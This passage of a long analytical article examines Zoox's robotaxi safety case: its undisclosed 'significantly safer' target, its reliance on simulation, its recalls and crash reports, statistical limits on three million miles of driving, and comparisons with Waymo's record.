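Zoox says its robotaxis must be "significantly safer" than human drivers before it clears them for public roads. As The Next Web pointed out, Zoox has never said how much safer, and it has not published the CIF estimate for its current fleet.

Both omissions are serious because the target determines what passes the gate. In the invented example, suppose an update raises the software's rate from 0.5 to 0.8 and the total to 0.95. If "significantly safer" means 10 percent fewer collisions than human drivers, the limit is 1.62 and the update passes easily, but if it means half as many, the limit is 0.9 and the update fails.

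Levinson was already using the words "significantly safer" in 2021. According to the profile of him on CEOInterviews, he said in mid-2025 that Zoox's internal bar required the robotaxi to be "many, many times better than humans" at avoiding collisions. That sounds like a more demanding target, but he gave no number either time. Zoox may have good commercial reasons to keep the details of its simulations private, but publishing only the target and the result seems unlikely to tell competitors much.

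No outside body has certified the case either. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* notes that the framework reflects the company's own methodology and assumptions. Zoox chose the hazards, weights, benchmark and target, then judged whether it had passed. Developers largely make this decision themselves because no federal performance standard exists. Zoox's answer may still be right, but an error in its assumptions could survive every release. If the simulations in the example had missed half of the software's collisions, the true total would be 1.15 per million miles, and the robotaxi would be about 1.6 times safer than human drivers instead of 2.8.

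Publishing the method was still worthwhile. Axios argues that it gives regulators and academics something concrete to examine, and The Next Web found the engineering "specific enough to argue with". Before, Zoox had offered only a general assurance, but critics can now ask, for example, how it estimates its exposure to rare hazards.

### Zoox's reply and the road data

Waymo drove millions of supervised miles before it removed its drivers. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, told Axios that because Zoox's vehicle has no human controls, the company had to rely more on analysis and simulation "rather than just driving a lot of miles". Zoox then started with a small fleet and regularly compared the robotaxis' performance with its predictions. By August 2026 it had three million miles of driving, which Hommes said gave it "quite a high confidence"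 in those predictions.

The first part of this reply explains why Zoox chose the method, but Zoox had imposed the constraint on itself. The engineers who wanted to keep the steering wheel had proposed a way around it, but Levinson's side won the argument. The missing controls also didn't prevent Zoox from driving supervised miles in its Toyotas. The Next Web wrote that Zoox uses the analytical approach because it lacks the mileage.

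A better argument for analysis is that software changes often, so a fleet's past miles come from different versions. No company could drive hundreds of millions of miles to test each update before releasing it, so every company has to predict how safe the update will be.

Three million miles can test such a prediction more thoroughly for frequent events than for rare ones. In the invented example, a robotaxi fleet as safe as predicted would have about two collisions in that distance, and human drivers would have between five and six. Observing two would be encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of two or fewer. Hard braking and near misses happen more often, so they could provide a better test of the model if they are a good guide to crashes.

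Three million miles can confirm almost nothing about deaths, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death. A fleet with an average human record would very probably have no deaths in three million miles either. The fatality part of CIF therefore depends almost entirely on analysis. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know" for the whole industry, including Zoox.

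### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo also decides for itself when its cars are ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it makes a major software update, moves to a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Waymo's standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk". It holds that no single measure can establish this, so it combines numerical results with qualitative judgements. An internal safety board and a steering committee take part in the decision. Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues had earlier set out Waymo's overall approach in *Building a credible case for safety* and offered it as a blueprint for other companies.

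Zoox's standard is easier to state and, in principle, to test, because "safer than human drivers" is a claim about rates, while deciding what is "unreasonable" requires judgement. But Zoox loses much of that advantage by withholding the numbers. Waymo's announcement of its criteria also omits numerical targets, so the two companies differ less on readiness before launch than their reputations suggest.

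Waymo is well ahead of Zoox in checking its safety judgement after launch. It publishes its results on the road, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and presents them as a retrospective check on the judgement it makes through its safety case. Waymo has also had an outside check, while Zoox's process has had none that is comparable. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. This is strong evidence that Waymo's process has approved safe cars, though it does not validate each of its twelve criteria.

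### What Zoox knew in September 2025

The August 2026 framework describes how Zoox clears its vehicles now, but does not show what the company had calculated when it opened in Las Vegas. Levinson's remarks that June make clear that a safety case existed, but Zoox has not published the estimate and target it used then, or said whether it has changed the method since. Hommes said the company updates its data regularly, so the estimate has presumably changed.

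The federal documents do not supply the missing information. NHTSA's letter of 4 August 2025 required the robotaxis to run a particular version of the software or a later one at least as capable, but the version number is redacted in the public copy. To run more than fifty vehicles at once, Zoox had to provide measurements from its August driving, "consistent with previously submitted data", but the description of those measurements is also redacted. NHTSA withheld all the attachments to Zoox's request because the company had asked for confidential treatment. Zoox's application for the commercial exemption covers the driving system's capabilities, but it is also public only in redacted form, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).

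NHTSA therefore knew more than the public did. It had some of Zoox's data before the launch. The letter also required the company to report each vehicle's mileage every month, so the agency could calculate a crash rate itself. It is unknown whether the agency ever saw a CIF estimate.

Zoox also had much less driving behind its predictions at the time. Fortune (2025) reported in mid-December that the robotaxis had passed one million miles a few weeks earlier, so the company had driven less than that when it opened in Las Vegas. On the invented figures, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had almost an even chance of covering a million miles with one collision or none. Zoox could not have known from road experience by then whether its prediction was right, so the decision to launch must have depended mainly on the analysis. If Zoox released its estimate from September 2025, outsiders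 could compare it with the results of the miles driven since. That would be a fairer test than using an estimate the company has been free to revise.

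## What the road record shows

Zoox's robotaxis have driven few miles by the standards of road-safety research. Levinson said they reached one million miles around the start of December 2025, Gerut reported, and by August 2026 the total was three million, according to Axios. That total almost certainly excludes the retrofitted Toyotas, because Levinson said at the Las Vegas launch that they had already driven millions of miles. Zoox does not seem to have announced a newer total. If the robotaxis kept driving about a quarter of a million miles a month, they would have reached nearly four million by early December 2026.

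### Crashes and recalls

The first crashes to prompt a federal investigation involved retrofitted test vehicles, each with a safety driver. In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, a Toyota Highlander braked hard for a cyclist beside it as a motorcyclist behind sped up, apparently to overtake, and the motorcycle hit the back of the car. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), this braking fault could occur when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the adjacent crosswalk. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox test car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the car. Both motorcyclists had minor injuries.

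Zoox took temporary precautions within a day of each crash, then updated the test cars in July and the robotaxis in November. In a chronology published by NHTSA, the company said it had told the agency that neither problem was a defect, since the situations were unlikely and the harm was slight. It filed a recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position", and said that neither problem had ever occurred on a robotaxi. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), however, concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three caused injuries. NHTSA closed the case partly because Zoox's data showed that the update had resolved the problem.

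Levinson seems to have said little in public about any of Zoox's recalls. He came closest at the HumanX conference, the week before this recall made the news. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that a vehicle watching 300 objects can easily "overreact" to one of them, and "then you get a really jerky ride". He presented this as a comfort problem, although needless braking had by then contributed to four collisions.

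Zoox's cars may also have hurt the company's own staff. TechCrunch counted up to eight injuries to Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025 in federal workplace-safety data, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026). The cars had braked or swerved suddenly without hitting anything, so a count of crashes would not include these injuries. Some of the drivers hurt at Waymo and Zoox needed months off work, according to Richman's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026). The Zoox vehicles were converted Toyotas, although that title refers to robotaxis.

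The next two crashes involved robotaxis with nobody inside. On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, one collided with a passenger car, but nobody was injured. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox explained that when a car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, the robotaxi's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep moving, plan a path on that basis and be unable to respond in time. This happened only above 40 miles per hour. Zoox stopped all driverless driving, resumed on slower roads two days later and had updated every vehicle by 17 April. The affected software had been on the road since August 2024, so Zoox's checks had missed the fault for eight months.

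On 8 May 2025 an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it, suffering minor injuries. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that its software could lose track of a person lying right next to a vehicle that was stopped or moving slower than half a metre per second. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox again stopped all driverless driving until it had updated the fleet on 21 May. The fault could have had far worse results. Zipper recounts how, in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi moved off with a pedestrian pinned underneath and dragged the person.

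Zoox knew about its next fault before it opened its service to the public. On 26 August 2025, fifteen days before the Las Vegas launch, a robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December Zoox had found 62 cases of vehicles needlessly crossing a lane line at or near an intersection, none of which led to a collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. Zoox corrected some of these causes in November and others on 19 December.

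Zoox was therefore still working on the problem when it launched in both cities. The filing mentions no pause like those in April and May. It also counts robotaxis and test cars together, so it is unclear how many of the 62 vehicles were carrying passengers.

The robotaxi may not have been at fault in the collision of 17 January 2026. Jamel Durden, a street-outreach worker in San Francisco, was getting out of a parked 1977 Cadillac when the robotaxi struck the opening door. Durden's manager told Mission Local (2026) that Durden had a smashed hand, and pain in the neck and back. Zoox said that the door opened suddenly, that "contact was unavoidable" and that the robotaxi did not strike Durden. A Zoox employee riding in the robotaxi was unhurt, according to TechCrunch's *San Francisco Police Department investigating Zoox collision with a parked car*.

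It is unclear what the police concluded, and Zoox did not issue a recall. California law requires people to check for traffic before they open a car door, but a careful driver might still have left more room. The video might settle that question, but Zoox said it would share it with regulators and not release it.

The most recent recall followed an incident at a fire scene on 20 June 2026, which The Next Web places in Las Vegas. Before firefighters had put out cones, an empty robotaxi drove through the smoke into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox told NHTSA that nobody was hurt and that it had found no similar events. Robotaxis from other companies had also caused trouble at emergency scenes, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

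| Recall filed | Vehicles | Fault | First event described | Days from that event to the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 258 | Needless hard braking | Motorcycle crash, April 2024 | 197 |
| May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction about a car leaving a driveway | Car collision, April 2025 | 9 |
| May 2025 | 270 | Losing track of a person lying beside the vehicle | E-scooter collision, May 2025 | 13 |
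| December 2025 | 332 | Needless lane crossings near intersections | Wide turn, August 2025 | 115 |
| July 2026 | 105 | Failing to detect heavy smoke | Fire scene, June 2026 | 25 |

*Zoox, Inc. Recalls Reported in 2025* gives a total of about 1,130 vehicles for that year's four recalls, but much of that total is the same fleet counted again in each recall. The July 2026 recall covered only robotaxis.

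### Early repairs or missed hazards

On a favourable reading of these recalls, Zoox finds faults and fixes them before they do much harm. In three of the five cases, it updated the whole affected fleet within four weeks. It stopped driverless driving twice, and it recalled the lane-crossing software although no crash had occurred. A recall is also weak evidence that a company is unsafe overall. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove into closed construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, but Waymo's crash record is much better than that of human drivers.

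The less favourable reading is that Zoox's safety case missed hazards it should have caught. In all five cases, the company's own chronology begins with something going wrong on a public road. Most of the situations were ordinary, such as a car edging out of a driveway. Others were rarer but foreseeable. Cruise's experience in 2023 had shown the danger of a robotaxi moving off with someone on the ground, and Zoox's federal permission already ruled out driving in heavy smoke.

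The evidence supports both readings. Zoox usually responds quickly once it sees a problem, but its hazard analysis and simulations missed all five faults. That is a reason to doubt its safety estimate, which relies heavily on simulation, but it doesn't refute Zoox's claim to be safer than human drivers, since the estimate allows for some collisions. Four of the faults came to light before the robotaxis had driven a million miles and only one in the next two million, which is mildly encouraging. However, five faults are too few to establish a trend, and the first involved test cars.

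### Why 156 crashes are not a crash rate

By 17 August 2026 NHTSA had logged 156 crashes involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode, up from 123 in March. These crashes and the three million miles come from different sets of vehicles, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningless rate. That rate would be 52 crashes per million miles, about thirteen times the human rate in the best independent study.

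The log includes retrofitted cars with safety drivers, while the three million miles appear to cover only robotaxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, found 53 usable Zoox crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, about a third of the later total, and classed none of them as driverless. Nobody outside Zoox knows how many miles the test cars drove, so outsiders can't calculate a combined crash rate either.

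Most of the crashes were also minor. According to the study, a reasonable person would have reported only five of the 53 to the police, and perhaps five more. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact. NHTSA then set a minimum level of property damage for reporting, so later counts are not comparable with earlier ones.

The log does not establish fault either. In one case from July 2025, an SUV pushed a pickup into a Zoox Highlander stopped at a red light, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). Platform Aeronaut also describes two other crashes in the log. In one, a car making a U-turn touched a double-parked robotaxi that was waiting for its next ride. In the other, a person was driving the Zoox car manually, and the other driver had run a red light. The companies write these accounts themselves, and a vehicle hit from behind can still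 share the blame, as the motorcycle crashes showed.

A fair rate would need crashes above a fixed severity and miles from the same vehicles, on roads for which a human rate exists.

### What three million miles can show

Nobody is known to have died in a crash involving a Zoox robotaxi. We can use the number of miles driven without a death to estimate an upper limit on the death rate. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which happens when *rN* is almost exactly 3. The limit is therefore about 3/*N* deaths per mile.

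For three million miles, the upper limit is one death per million miles. Zipper puts the American average at one death per 80 million miles, so the upper limit for Zoox is 80 times the national rate. Zoox is very unlikely to be that dangerous, but the absence of deaths cannot rule it out.

Zoox would need to drive 240 million miles without a death to bring the limit down to the national rate. That would take about eighty years at its recent pace. With 2,500 vehicles, the most its federal exemption allows in a year, it would take roughly three years if each vehicle drove as much as it does now.

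Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, including 1.49 that caused injury. At that rate, they would have about twelve crashes in three million miles, four or five of them with injuries. If Zoox's robotaxis had been in only five crashes serious enough to report over that distance, that would be good evidence in their favour, because a fleet with the human rate would have about a 2 percent chance of five or fewer.

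Zoox has not published that number. At least two robotaxi crashes, the e-scooter collision and the car-door collision, injured someone. If those were the only ones, the record would look better than the human average, but a fleet with the human rate would still have about an 18 percent chance of two or fewer injury crashes. The log may include others. The comparison is also rough because the human figures come from Waymo's cities and cover only crashes reported to police, and the e-scooter collision might never have been reported.

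### Waymo's record and the dispute over it

Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles, about ninety times as many as Zoox. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, the company calculates that over that distance, in five metropolitan areas, it had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. Carscoops argues that the true gap is probably wider because people leave many crashes unreported. But Waymo's benchmark may already correct for this, since the company's published research has used estimates of unreported crashes.

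The institute's study handled unreported crashes differently. The researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company's name on it. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police records from the same areas and years, excluding freeways. They estimated that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 percent. The judgements were subjective and the mileage data came from Waymo, but the researchers were independent of the company.

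Zipper had set out the case against such comparisons six months earlier. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo controlled the information and that its cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The later study partly addresses both objections, but it could not match Waymo's miles with human drivers' miles by speed limit. In that study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

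Phil Koopman pointed out that robotaxis spend much of their time empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. In the study, about half the Waymo vehicles in crashes that met its severity threshold had nobody aboard. Empty vehicles make Waymo's injury figures look better, but they do not explain why Waymo had fewer crashes of all kinds. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted to know how much remote staff contribute. Waymo cited an outside audit that found its remote assistance followed industry best practice, but that finding does not measure how often staff prevent a crash.

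Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, noted that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, a worse rate than the American average, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. This is the weakest of the objections, because average drivers would have nearly an even chance of two or more fatal crashes over that distance. Both Raifman and Waymo accept that the company has not driven far enough to be judged on deaths alone.

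It is harder to answer Koopman's point that a software update can make a fleet safer or more dangerous overnight. He suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replied that it tests every major update thoroughly. The problem is worse for Zoox because it has driven so few miles. If it had restarted its count after the smoke update of July 2026, it would have had well under a million miles when it published its safety framework a month later.

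Waymo's results can't be credited to Zoox, which uses different software in a different vehicle and has its own remote staff. Robotaxi companies can differ greatly. Cruise also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, and in the institute's data 35 percent of its crashes were, or may have been, serious enough to report, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. These are shares of each company's crashes, not rates per mile, but they give no reason to assume that all robotaxis are equally safe. Joseph Young, a spokesperson for the institute, told Zipper that there was too little data on Zoox's service "to draw any conclusions".

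Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and place, listing driverless and supervised miles separately. Zoox already gives NHTSA monthly mileage for its robotaxis, so it could publish most of this without collecting new data.
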